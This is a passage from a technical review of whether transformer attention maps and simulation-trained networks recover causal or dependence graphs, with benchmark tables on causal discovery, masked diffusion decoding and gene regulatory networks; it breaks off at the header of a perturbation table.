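Ke and colleagues also show that the average loss is lowest when the network outputs the probability of each graph given the dataset, with the simulator's distribution as the prior. Suppose a dataset of two variables is four times as likely with an edge between them as without one. If the simulator put an edge in half of its graphs, the ideal output for the edge is 4/5 = 0.8. If it put an edge in one graph out of ten, the odds are 4 to 9 and the ideal output is 0.31. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore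 give an edge in the first case but not in the second, although the data are the same.

### Attention over variables and samples

CSIvA, the transformer of Ke and colleagues, treats each cell of the dataset as a token, so 1,000 samples of ten variables make 10,000 tokens. Its layers alternate between letting each cell attend to the other variables in the same sample and letting it attend to the same variable in the other samples. An extra row records which variable, if any, an experimenter had set in each sample, and an extra column collects a summary vector for each variable. From these summaries, a decoder writes the adjacency matrix one entry at a time, taking the earlier entries into account. The design allows cycles, but the team found none in the graphs it checked.

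The layers that attend across variables compute a separate attention map for every sample, so each head produces about a thousand maps for this dataset. These maps control how information moves between columns, and no term in the loss compares them with the graph. The predicted edges come from the decoder.

The main test used three published networks of 8, 11 and 20 variables. The table shows the Hamming distance, the number of entries in the predicted adjacency matrix that differ from the true one.

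| Method | Asia (8) | Sachs (11) | Child (20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty graph | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| NOTEARS | 14 | 22 | 23 |
| DCDI | 7 | 33 | 18 |
| ENCO | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| CSIvA | 3 | 5 | 10 |

NOTEARS fits a linear model under a constraint that rules out cycles, and it uses only observational data. The other three methods also use experiments that set one variable at a time, so ENCO, a neural method, is the most informative comparison. CSIvA made between a quarter and a half fewer errors than ENCO, although its training included none of these networks. However, the test data, including the experiments, were simulated from the published networks rather than measured. Enough experiments determine the direction of every arrow, and CSIvA's errors fell almost steadily as the share of experimental samples rose from zero to 100%.

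### Attention on covariance matrices

Froehlich and Koeppl (2024), in *Graph Structure Inference with BAM*, start with the undirected graph. Their network, BAM, classifies every pair of variables as a skeleton edge, a moralised edge or no edge. A skeleton edge joins a direct cause and its effect, and a moralised edge joins two variables that have no direct link but share an effect. In the collider X0 → X1 ← X2, the pairs X0 - X1 and X1 - X2 are skeleton edges and X0 - X2 is a moralised edge. The two kinds of edge together make up the conditional dependence graph, and the skeleton edges alone are the causal graph without its arrows.

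BAM begins with the same alternating attention as CSIvA and uses it to turn the dataset into 100 transformed copies, or channels. It then computes a covariance matrix for each channel. A covariance matrix of the original data alone would miss some dependence. For instance, if X0 is symmetric around zero and X1 is its square plus noise, their correlation is zero, but their covariance is nonzero in a channel that squares every column.

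The layers that follow have to respect a property of covariance matrices. Such a matrix is positive semi-definite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance, and an ordinary attention layer would not preserve this. BAM's bilinear attention replaces a covariance matrix Σ by

AΣA

where A is a symmetric attention matrix. The result is the covariance matrix of the variables after A has mixed them, so it is always valid. The keys K and queries Q are themselves sums of the channels' covariance matrices with non-negative weights, and the scores are S = KQK. To keep A symmetric, Froehlich and Koeppl change the softmax:

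A_ij = exp(S_ij) / √(r_i r_j)

where r_i is the sum of exp(S_im) over row i. If S were the correlation matrix of the Gaussian chain, an ordinary softmax would give 0.325 for X0 on X1 and 0.310 for X1 on X0. The modified one gives 0.318 both ways, and the rows no longer sum exactly to 1.

After several such layers, BAM takes the matrix logarithm of each channel, and ordinary layers turn the results into class probabilities. The logarithms of a covariance matrix and its inverse, the precision matrix, differ only in sign, so this step keeps the information in the precision matrix. In a smaller version of the network, removing the bilinear layers raised the loss from 0.173 to 0.202, and removing the logarithm as well raised it to 0.271.

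The matrix A is not the graph, although it is symmetric and the same size as an adjacency matrix. Entry (i, j) of the output is the sum of A_ik Σ_kl A_lj over all k and l, so it depends on all of row i and column j of A. Froehlich and Koeppl point out that a single A_ij therefore does not measure the influence of one variable on another. BAM also has ten bilinear layers with 100 channels each, so it produces 1,000 such matrices for one dataset.

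The training simulations used random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with 50 to 1,000 samples. The dependencies were Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate smooth functions well. On undirected graphs, BAM had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than PC, the graphical lasso and a dozen other methods for most kinds of dependence. It also beat AVICI, another attention network that learns from simulations, after AVICI was retrained on the same polynomials.

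BAM's advantage was smaller for directed graphs. For these, another network checks each moralised pair for the shared effect and draws the arrows that the data determine. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for directed graphs, with 200 samples each.

| Dependence in the test data | 10 variables | 20 variables | 50 variables | 100 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chebyshev polynomials, as in training | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
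| Linear | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Square | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Cube | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

BAM did best on the training family at every size. Some of the gap may arise because a cube is harder for any method. With 100 variables and only 50 samples, no method in the comparison made fewer errors on directed graphs than predicting an empty graph would.

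### A graph in the last attention layer

In ADAG, by contrast, an attention layer does produce the edges. Yin, Gao and Yu (2025), in *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale*, make each variable one token, whose vector is simply the list of its samples. After 15 to 20 attention layers, the last one has no values to average. Its scores, multiplied by a trained matrix P, are the output:

A = P (H W_Q W_Kᵀ Hᵀ) / √d

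Here H holds the token vectors and d is the number of variables. Entry (i, j) of A estimates the coefficient of X_i in a linear equation for X_j. Yin and colleagues leave out the softmax, so coefficients can be negative and a row can be all zeros, unlike in an ordinary attention layer. The matrix P mixes the rows, so the raw scores do not directly give the edges.

ADAG also departs from the recipe above, because it trains without true graphs. The loss measures how well the estimated equations reconstruct each dataset, under the same constraint against cycles as in NOTEARS. In effect, the network learns to produce in one pass what NOTEARS finds by optimising separately for each dataset.

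With 20 variables, ADAG made 0.22 errors per graph, compared with 2.70 for NOTEARS and 0.64 for MultiDAG, which fits the test datasets jointly. ADAG took less than a thousandth of a second per dataset, while NOTEARS took six seconds. However, all training and test graphs shared one causal order, which determines the direction of every arrow, and ADAG had at least 70,000 training datasets from which to learn it. The test graphs also apparently used the same few edges, which may make the test easier still. With five variables, a fixed order allows ten possible edges, but the estimated graphs varied along only five directions, each matching one edge.

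In the team's other setting, every dataset has the same graph and only the coefficients change. ADAG made 0.24 errors there, but a program that always returned the training graph would make none. This setting can therefore test coefficient estimates but not the discovery of edges.

The test on real data has a related problem. The Sachs data are measurements of 11 signalling proteins in cells, with a graph of 17 edges that biologists broadly accept. Yin and colleagues generated 100,000 training graphs that followed the causal order of this accepted graph, so the training data contained part of the answer. With 100 samples, ADAG then made 13 errors, compared with 19 for NOTEARS and 17 for a graph with no edges.

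### What the network inherits from the simulator

The main objection to this approach is that a network trained on simulations takes on the simulator's assumptions, because even the ideal network outputs a probability under the simulator's prior. In 2015, Lopez-Paz and colleagues hoped that learning from examples would reduce the need for explicit assumptions about how the data arose. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CSIvA on the smallest possible problem, two variables with an arrow in one direction or the other, and no experimental data.

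A network cannot learn to infer causal direction from linear Gaussian data, because such data do not determine it. Uniform noise or a nonlinear relation usually leaves evidence of the direction that the network can learn to detect. Montagna and colleagues trained CSIvA on 15,000 datasets from one family of systems at a time. On new datasets from the same family, it made few errors and roughly matched classical methods designed for that family. It failed to generalise to kinds of relation or noise that were missing from its training data.

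Classical methods also make assumptions, which users accept when they choose the algorithm. A trained network's assumptions are in its training data, where they are easier to overlook. Training on several families at once improved generalisation considerably, but if X0 → X1 in one family can produce the same distribution as X1 → X0 in another, a network trained on both cannot determine the edge's direction from that distribution.

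CSIvA's original tests suggested that it was robust to such shifts, but apart from the tests on published networks, they varied only the density of the graphs and one parameter of the simulator. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made larger changes. A network trained and tested on Chebyshev polynomials found the undirected edges with a ROC AUC of 1.00. A network trained on another family of random smooth functions scored 0.58 on the same polynomials, close to chance. Changing the type of graph or noise reduced performance less. Performance also fell when the training data contained every kind of relation, graph and noise in the test data, but not in the same combination. These networks were trained on only 2,000 datasets, so broader training might have prevented some of the failures.

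Results from a larger model partly support that reading. *Arrow* (2026) presents a pretrained network for causal graphs and tests it on graph types, functions and noise that its simulator did not produce. New graph types and noise reduced its accuracy modestly, and new functions had the largest effect, as in Deng and colleagues' tests.

Deng and colleagues also compared PC with the published version of AVICI, which was trained on a wide range of simulated systems. The table shows ROC AUC.

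| Method | Functions as in AVICI's training | Linear, uniform noise | Chebyshev polynomials | Sachs measurements | Simulated gene network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| AVICI | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Test-time training | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

AVICI was nearly perfect on familiar functions and clearly better than PC on the other simulated systems, but slightly worse than PC on the Sachs measurements. Its Sachs test was harder than CSIvA's because it used real measurements instead of samples from the published network.

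The last row shows the team's remedy, which builds a new simulator for each dataset. It starts from the graph that NOTEARS finds, then repeatedly adds, removes or reverses an edge, favouring graphs that fit the data with few edges. For each of the last 200 graphs, it fits the relations to the data and simulates a new dataset. A network trained on these 200 examples then predicts the graph of the original data. On the Sachs data, the NOTEARS graph scored 0.62, the best graph in the search 0.67 and the trained network 0.79, so training improved on the search. However, the method can no longer predict a graph in a single quick pass, and it depends on the starting graph. Starting the search from a random graph lowered the Sachs score to 0.59, below PC's.

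### Comparisons across many simulators

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods, seven of them pretrained, on 1,200 simulated systems. A program generated 1,000 at random, 100 represent everyday operations such as healthcare or urban transport, and 100 are built around scientific formulas. The table shows F1 for directed edges inferred from 1,000 observational samples. GIES is a classical method that searches for the best-scoring graph. The control puts the variables in a random order and runs regressions.

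| Method | Type | Random systems | Everyday operations | Scientific formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoundCause | Pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | Classical | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | Pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Arrow | Pretrained | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| AVICI | Pretrained | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | Classical | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
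| Random-order control | Control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The best pretrained network beat every classical method on all three groups, but GIES, a classical method, beat most of the pretrained networks. AVICI and Arrow performed about as well as PC.

The networks' ranking changed again on 13 real datasets with published graphs. CDFM led with an F1 of 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. These averages are rough because scores varied widely between datasets and some of the graphs were specified by experts without independent proof that they are correct. Even so, a network's rank on simulated systems was a poor predictor of its rank on real ones.

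Pretraining also makes scores on simulated data harder to interpret, since a network may do well because its training simulator resembles the benchmark's. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing each network's results on the kinds of system its documented training covered with its results on the kinds it did not. The networks' leads were only modestly smaller on the unfamiliar kinds, so overlap does not seem to explain most of the differences. Later networks could still be trained on the published test systems, so the team has withheld half of its systems.

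More data did not always help either. On systems of 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 samples to 0.66 with 10,000. The F1 scores of Arrow and CauScale, another pretrained network, peaked at 1,000 to 2,000 samples and then fell, CauScale's from 0.41 to 0.35. An ideal network's accuracy would not fall on average as the sample grows, so the probabilities from Arrow and CauScale cannot be close to the ideal ones for large datasets.

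## Whether training for prediction rewards the right graph

Unlike networks trained on simulated graphs, most attention models learn only to predict, so reading their attention maps as graphs assumes that good prediction leads to the right graph. Two experiments tested this assumption against known graphs and got opposite results. Dubbeldam and colleagues trained four networks to predict one column of a table, and the graphs inside them were no better than chance. *DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to fill in any missing token of a short sequence, and its attention weights separated true edges from non-edges with a ROC AUC of 0.93.

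### Tables with one target column

Dubbeldam and colleagues generated six tables of ten variables each. For the three Gaussian tables, they drew a random graph in which each pair of variables had a 26.7% chance of an edge, then a precision matrix with zeros for the pairs without an edge. They generated the other three tables from smooth nonlinear equations with added noise. In both cases, an edge means that two variables are dependent given the other variables in the table.

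They picked one column of each table at random as the target and trained each network to minimise the squared error on that column, using 1,000 to 4,000 rows. T2G-Former, like FT-Transformer, has one token per column, while INCE and FiGNN are graph neural networks that start from a complete graph.

The team turned FT-Transformer's attention into an adjacency matrix by averaging its maps over test samples, heads and layers. They then set the diagonal to zero, because a variable's weight on itself is not an edge. They also divided each row by its largest entry, because a variable can have two strong neighbours but a softmax row cannot contain two weights close to 1. The table shows the resulting ROC AUC after training on 4,000 rows. BDgraph is a Bayesian method that estimates a Gaussian graph from all the columns together.

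| Table | FT-Transformer | T2G-Former | INCE | FiGNN | BDgraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

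Averaged over the tables, all four networks score close to 0.5, which is chance. BDgraph's scores on the Gaussian tables show that the graph could be recovered from that data. Scarce data does not explain the networks' low scores, since they stayed near chance with up to 100,000 rows, although the team ran that test on only two tables and without tuning the networks.

The averages don't show how much scores varied between tables. FT-Transformer scored 0.71 on one nonlinear table and 0.37 on another, while repeated runs on the same table differed by only about 0.05. A map of pure noise would not score consistently above chance on one table and below it on another, so the weights contain a systematic pattern other than the graph.

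The team also measured how much the networks would gain from using the true graph, by masking every connection that graph lacks and training again. The table shows R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains, for the first nonlinear dataset.

| Network | 1,000 rows, all connections | 1,000 rows, true edges only | 4,000 rows, all connections | 4,000 rows, true edges only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
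| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that learning the structure accurately improves predictions. This held for most of the networks when data were scarce. But with 4,000 rows, FT-Transformer predicted almost equally well with and without the true graph, so its training loss did little to favor learning the graph. On the first Gaussian table, the gain was already tiny at 1,000 rows (0.793 against 0.795).

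Masking also changes the target's row and the other rows at once, so the whole gain could come from keeping non-neighbours out of the target's row, which is ordinary variable selection. FiGNN, which has no target token and predicts by pooling all the columns, did not gain consistently from the mask. T2G-Former gained less from the mask when the team rebuilt it to pool its tokens in the same way.

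### Sequences in which any token can be the target

Kim and colleagues used a masked diffusion model, a transformer that learns to restore randomly hidden tokens. It generates a sequence by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. Their sequences have nine tokens. X1 to X5 are independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2, and each of Y1 to Y4 is the sum of two neighbouring X's modulo 3, so Y1 = (X1 + X2) mod 3. The reference graph connects the three tokens in each sum to one another, which gives 12 edges among 36 pairs.

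The experiment used 30 trained models with eight layers each. Each pair's score was its attention weight averaged over both directions, all heads and the last two layers. The scores, measured while the models filled in sequences one token at a time, had an average ROC AUC of 0.928. True edges had on average 2.2 times the weight of non-edges.

This result is stronger than it looks, because every pair of tokens in these sequences is marginally independent. Ranking pairs by correlation or mutual information would give a ROC AUC of 0.5, and ranking them by proximity in the sequence, a common bias of attention, would give 0.48. The proofs about gradient descent left open whether training can find parents that carry no information individually. Training found such parents here, at least in a deep model that saw as much data as it needed (there are only 243 valid sequences).

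The 12 edges of the reference graph join tokens that share a rule. The strict definition would join two tokens only if they are dependent given all the others. Only X1 - Y1 and X5 - Y4 would then be edges, because the sums contain no noise and most tokens are fixed once all the others are known. X2, for example, equals Y2 − X3 modulo 3. The two definitions would agree if the rules were noisy, as they are in Dubbeldam and colleagues' tables.

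Masked training still rewards learning the rules. Y1 can be computed from X1 and X2, or from X1, X3 and Y2, but when tokens are hidden at random, the smaller set is fully visible more often.

### Filling in several tokens at once

Kim and colleagues wanted the graph for a practical purpose. LLaDA and Dream, masked diffusion language models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, can fill in many words in one step, but they predict each word separately. Given "The capital of _ is _", such a model might choose France for the first gap and London for the second, each plausible alone. Words that depend on each other should therefore go in different steps, and the attention map might show which ones do. DAPD works as follows:

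1. Score each pair of hidden tokens by its attention weight, averaged over both directions, all heads and the last 30% of layers.
2. Rank the tokens by the sum of their scores times the model's confidence in its prediction for them.
3. Go down the ranking and select each token whose scores with all the tokens selected so far are below a low threshold.
4. Fill in the selected tokens together, then compute a new graph.

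Once half of the text is filled in, the method also uses confidence, considering only predictions with a probability above 0.9. The table compares it on LLaDA with Fast-dLLM, which fills in every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

| Benchmark | Fast-dLLM accuracy | Steps | DAPD accuracy | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2% | 92 | 36.6% | 45 |
| MBPP (programming) | 20.6% | 42 | 40.4% | 38 |
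| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8% | 73 | 71.7% | 49 |
| Math500 (competition mathematics) | 28.0% | 96 | 29.0% | 59 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.3% | 100 | 62.0% | 50 |

DAPD roughly halved the number of steps on three benchmarks, with similar or better accuracy. It lost five points on GSM8K. Its large lead on MBPP depends on the settings, since Fast-dLLM also reached 40.4% in another configuration, though that took 153 steps.

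The most relevant test for dependence put five unrelated trivia questions in each prompt, so the answers to different questions should be independent. DAPD worked on all five at once and needed 66 steps, compared with 124 for Fast-dLLM and 256 for filling in one token at a time, and its accuracy was within a percentage point of theirs. On a benchmark of small Latin squares and Sudokus, where the dependencies are strict, DAPD used fewer steps than Fast-dLLM but scored slightly lower (27.3 against 29.6).

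None of these benchmarks has a known graph over its words, so they test whether attention is useful for scheduling. Other groups have checked more directly whether it tracks dependence. In *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026) filled in one hidden token in LLaDA and Dream and measured how much the prediction for each of seven other hidden tokens changed. Within a partly finished text, the rank correlation between that change and the last layer's attention was positive but modest, averaging 0.20 to 0.44 depending on the model and the task.

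They also built an arithmetic test in which two hidden numbers belonged either to the same equation or to different ones. LLaDA's attention between the numbers was almost four times as high when they were in the same equation, and Dream's was twice as high. However, numbers in the same equation are also closer together, so attention that merely favoured nearby tokens would produce a similar gap.

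Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They studied DOS, a method that next fills in the token that attends most to the tokens already in place. On Sudoku, where each cell depends on its row, column and box, DOS filled in the grid almost exactly from left to right, whether it used attention from the first layer or the last layers. LLaDA got 22% of the cells right with DOS, compared with 39% when it filled in the cell with the clearest prediction first.

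LLaDA itself evidently relied on the right cells. On 4 × 4 puzzles, its error rate in predicting a cell was 1% after the team revealed seven cells that constrain it and 60% after they revealed seven that do not. DOS adds up a token's attention to everything in place, including the prompt, so its failure is weaker evidence about individual pairs.

Berrayana and colleagues also ran DAPD one token at a time and found no consistent advantage over ranking by confidence. Kim and colleagues designed DAPD for parallel steps, which this test removes, but the result suggests that the attention graph is not a good guide to the order of single tokens.

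### What one target leaves undetermined

The two experiments with known graphs differ in several ways at once:

| | Tables | Modulo-3 sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model predicts | One fixed column | Any hidden token |
| Data | Gaussian or smooth nonlinear, with noise | Exact rules over three tokens |
| Layers in the model | One to six, chosen by tuning | Eight |
| Layers in the average | All | Last two |
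| Treatment of the map | Rows divided by their maximum | Averaged with its transpose |
| ROC AUC | 0.33 to 0.75, about 0.5 on average | 0.93 |

Dubbeldam and colleagues' own explanation is the training objective. Their networks' loss depends only on the error for the target, so it does not require the rest of the graph to be right.

Suppose a network predicts only a target T from four inputs, A, B, C and D. In one graph, A is joined to each of the other four variables. In the other, A is joined only to T, and B, C and D form a triangle. T's only neighbour is A in both graphs, so the best prediction of T uses A alone, and the network can reach the same loss with the same weights in both cases. If every other token gives A a large weight and all remaining weights are small and equal, the attention map has a ROC AUC of 0.75 on the first graph and 0.44 on the second.

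That may be why the scores in the tables were consistently high on one graph and low on another. If attention goes to the columns that help to predict the target, the score depends on whether those columns have many neighbours. Dubbeldam and colleagues did not test this, but *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts one label per row. When TabPFN was given two informative columns among random ones, its attention spread over all the columns in the middle layers and settled on the two informative ones in the last. Such an attention map shows which columns matter for the label, but it would look the same whether or not the two columns depended on each other.

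A model that has to predict every variable must distinguish the two graphs, because it has to predict B from A in the first and from C and D in the second. Pseudo-likelihood, which underlies the proof for factored attention, requires the model to predict every variable, and masked training largely does too.

The architecture adds to the problem because FT-Transformer predicts from only the target token's final vector, so the loss has no gradient through the input columns' attention rows in the last layer. Those rows still contain weights, because all tokens share the same query and key matrices, but training never corrects them. In a single-layer model, this applies to every row except the target's.

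Such a map would score low even if the target's row were perfect. Consider a graph of ten variables and 12 edges in which the target has two neighbours. If the target's row ranks those neighbours above everything else in the map and its non-neighbours below everything else, and the other rows are random, the ROC AUC over all 90 ordered pairs is 0.59. Most of FT-Transformer's scores are lower still, so either the target's row was imperfect or the readout obscured it.

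Training a model to predict every variable is not enough for its attention weights to recover the graph. Wang and colleagues' forecasting models predict every variable, yet the attention weights of their four-layer models revealed little of the graph. Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer transformer to predict hidden symbols, and it only partly recovered the couplings.

### Layers, averaging and row correction

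Kim and colleagues tested the choice of layers directly. They computed the ROC AUC of the same eight-layer models with different averages:

| Layers averaged | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Last two | 0.93 |
| Last one | 0.92 |
| Last four | 0.90 |
| All eight | 0.87 |
| First four | 0.81 |
| First one | 0.73 |

Averaging over all layers, as Dubbeldam and colleagues did, lowers the score by 0.06 here, far too little to explain a drop to 0.5. Later layers also worked better for generating text. On HumanEval, Sahin and colleagues' method for choosing which tokens to fill in together solved 20.1% of the problems with attention from LLaDA's last layer, 15.2% with a middle layer, 9.8% with the first, and 5.5% when it ignored attention.

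The preference for late layers may not carry over to models with one target. In a masked model, every hidden token's row in the last layer feeds a prediction. In FT-Transformer, the input columns' rows are least constrained in the last layer, so keeping only late layers could make the graph worse. Dubbeldam and colleagues say they found no strong evidence that combining layers and heads differently would change their conclusions, but they do not report scores for separate layers.

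Dividing each row by its maximum could matter too. As with deleting an attention sink and rescaling the row, a column that puts nearly all its weight on itself ends up with strong edges to others, and ROC AUC compares these with the edges in every other row. In the ten-variable calculation above, if the target gives its second neighbour half the weight of its first and the other rows are nearly flat, the division lowers the ROC AUC from 0.59 to about 0.55. The division can therefore hide a signal, but whether it did so in these networks is unknown.

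### How much the data punish a wrong graph

How much a wrong graph hurts prediction depends on the data. If everything except Y1 is visible, a model that attends to X1 and X2 can predict Y1 perfectly, with a loss of 0, while a model that attends to X1 and X3 can do no better than guessing, with a loss of log 3 = 1.10. The difference is much smaller for Gaussian data. In the chain from the first section, predicting X2 from its indirect neighbour X0 leaves an error variance of 0.59, compared with 0.36 for the true neighbour and 1 for no information.

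Indirect correlation also offers attention many misleading candidates in the tables and none in the modulo-3 sequences, where no two tokens are correlated.

These are plausible reasons why the data matter, but neither team trained its model on the other's kind of data. Of the explanations considered here, only the choice of layers and the number of rows have been tested directly, and neither accounts for the gap. The effects of the objective, the data and the row correction remain conjecture in these two experiments. The argument about the objective is close to a proof for Gaussian tables, though, where the best prediction of the target is a weighted sum of its neighbours.

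### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use one transformer and one set of tables, and change one factor at a time. The transformer would be trained on three versions of the objective: predicting one fixed column, predicting one randomly chosen column from all the others, and predicting several hidden columns at once. The second version separates the effect of having more targets from the effect of hiding more data. The tables would include Gaussian data and modulo-3 sums. A random value would replace the sum in, say, one row out of ten, so that the reference graph is the same under both definitions of an edge.

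The ROC AUC should be computed separately for pairs that include the fixed target and for pairs of inputs, which number 9 and 36 in a table of ten variables. If the objective is responsible, the score for input pairs should rise when the model has to predict every column, while the score for target pairs stays about the same. If the data are responsible, a model with one fixed target should recover modulo-3 rules that do not involve the target. This seems unlikely, because those rules do not help it predict the target.

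The experiment also needs a way to measure, without relying on attention, what each model has learned. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026) define one for masked models in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. To score the dependence of token i on token j, they reveal each possible value of j, measure how much the predicted distribution for i changes, and average the changes, weighted by the model's probabilities for j. They measure change by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

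With X1 visible, an ideal model would score 2/3 for Y1 and X2, because revealing X2 changes its prediction for Y1 from one third on each value to certainty. With X1 hidden, it would score 0, so the measure has to cover different sets of visible tokens. If this score recovered the graph and the attention map did not, the problem would be in reading the graph from attention. If neither recovered it, the model would not have learned the dependence.

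Testing the layer and row-correction explanations requires no new training design. Dubbeldam and colleagues have published their code, so one could retrain the same networks, score each layer separately with and without the row correction, and see whether any layer exceeds 0.59 on the Gaussian tables.

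## Correlation or direct interaction: tests on genes and neurons

Most real data come without a known true graph, but genes and neurons are partial exceptions. Laboratory experiments provide separate evidence about which genes control which and which neurons connect, as solved structures do for protein contacts. With this evidence, researchers can ask whether an attention map that agrees with biology tracks correlation, direct interaction or causation.

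### What a reference gene network records

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of individual cells. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a directed graph with edges from transcription factors to the genes they regulate. Biologists have three main sources of evidence for these edges, and an edge has a different meaning under each.

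| Evidence | An edge marks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding experiments (ChIP-seq) | The factor attaches to DNA near the gene | Binding need not change the gene's activity |
| Curated databases (TRRUST, DoRothEA, OmniPath) | The literature reports a link | Unstudied links are missing |
| Perturbation experiments (Perturb-seq) | Turning one gene up or down changes the other | Indirect effects count too |

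In the chain X0 → X1 → X2, binding data should show two edges. Turning off X0 changes X1 and therefore X2, so perturbation data should also show an edge from X0 to X2. A correlation graph would include this third edge, but a method that perfectly separated direct from indirect links would omit it and lose points when scored against perturbation data.

Databases cause a different problem, because a pair that nobody has studied counts as a non-edge. In one kidney dataset, TRRUST listed only 51 of about 3.7 million ordered pairs of genes. The readout kept 100 targets for each of 1,930 genes, or 193,000 edges, so even if it had found all 51 listed pairs, its F1 would have been 0.0005.

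### From attention to a gene network

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers pretrained on tens of millions of human cells, with one token per gene. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes Geneformer's input as a list of a cell's genes, ranked by their relative expression. The model learns to restore randomly hidden genes, so any gene can be the target, as in the modulo-3 experiment. To get a network, researchers average the attention weights over cells and heads, often within one late layer, which leaves one score for each ordered pair of genes.

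The simplest baseline is co-expression, the correlation between two genes' RNA counts across cells. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) calls GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 the dominant baselines. Both resemble neighbourhood selection but predict each gene with ensembles of decision trees instead of a linear equation (*KINDLE*, 2025).

Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) present scPRINT, a transformer designed for this task and pretrained on more than 50 million cells. They compared its networks with the links in OmniPath for 26 cell types from kidney, retina and colon, using the same 1,024 cells per type for every method. They report that scPRINT beat scGPT, Geneformer and GENIE3 on most of their benchmarks.

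Kalfon and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cells from a published gene network, and only scPRINT recovered meaningful links. They suggest that the model had learned common gene connections during pretraining. If so, the result reflects biology learned in pretraining and provides little evidence about whether attention can find dependence in new data.

### Attention against co-expression

*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested scGPT and Geneformer much more broadly. Its preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), includes a direct comparison on brain tissue, with 500 cells and the 500 most variable genes. The table shows ROC AUC against curated links.

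| Method | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | 0.521 |
| Mutual information | 0.518 |
| GENIE3 | 0.523 |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.526 |
| Attention | 0.524 |

Attention matched the other methods, but all of them scored close to chance in this test. Kendiukhov suspects that the reference databases are the cause, since they are not specific to brain tissue. Across the study's other analyses, scGPT's score against TRRUST ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, depending on the tissue, the genes and the readout, so only comparisons on the same gene pairs are informative.

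One such comparison used K562, a leukaemia cell line. Geneformer's attention scored 0.66 against TRRUST, and correlation scored 0.63. Kendiukhov then removed whatever could be predicted from each gene's average expression, its variance and the share of cells in which it was not detected. Attention's score fell to 0.54, while correlation's fell only to 0.62, so most of attention's signal came from properties of single genes.

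A graph can score well just because databases list many more targets for some transcription factors than for others. Kendiukhov tested attention against a null model that kept the number of links per factor but not the links themselves. Attention still scored 0.63, close to its real score of 0.66.

The preprint's title claims more than this evidence supports. In both models, attention had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.42 with co-expression and of about zero with the curated links. The correlation with the curated links could be near zero even if attention ranked them well, because almost every entry in such a reference is zero. In another of the study's analyses, 61 of 75,962 pairs were true edges, and there even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only 0.05 with the reference. The correlation with co-expression means that co-expression explains only 10% to 18% of the variation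 in attention.

The published version is more favourable to attention. In Geneformer's late layers, attention kept 97% of its agreement with TRRUST after Kendiukhov controlled for the co-expression of each pair. Attention therefore contains information beyond co-expression. The K562 result suggests that much of this information is about which genes are active and variable, and a smaller part is about which gene regulates which.

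### Predicting what happens when a gene is turned down

Perturbation data avoid the databases' bias towards well-studied genes. Kendiukhov used experiments that turned down one gene at a time, and checked whether the attention between that gene and the others predicted which of them changed. The table's single-gene column comes from a regression on the same three properties as before, which contain no information about pairs. The last column shows how much adding the attention scores changed the regression's ROC AUC.

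| Experiment | Attention | Correlation | Single-gene properties | Change from adding attention |
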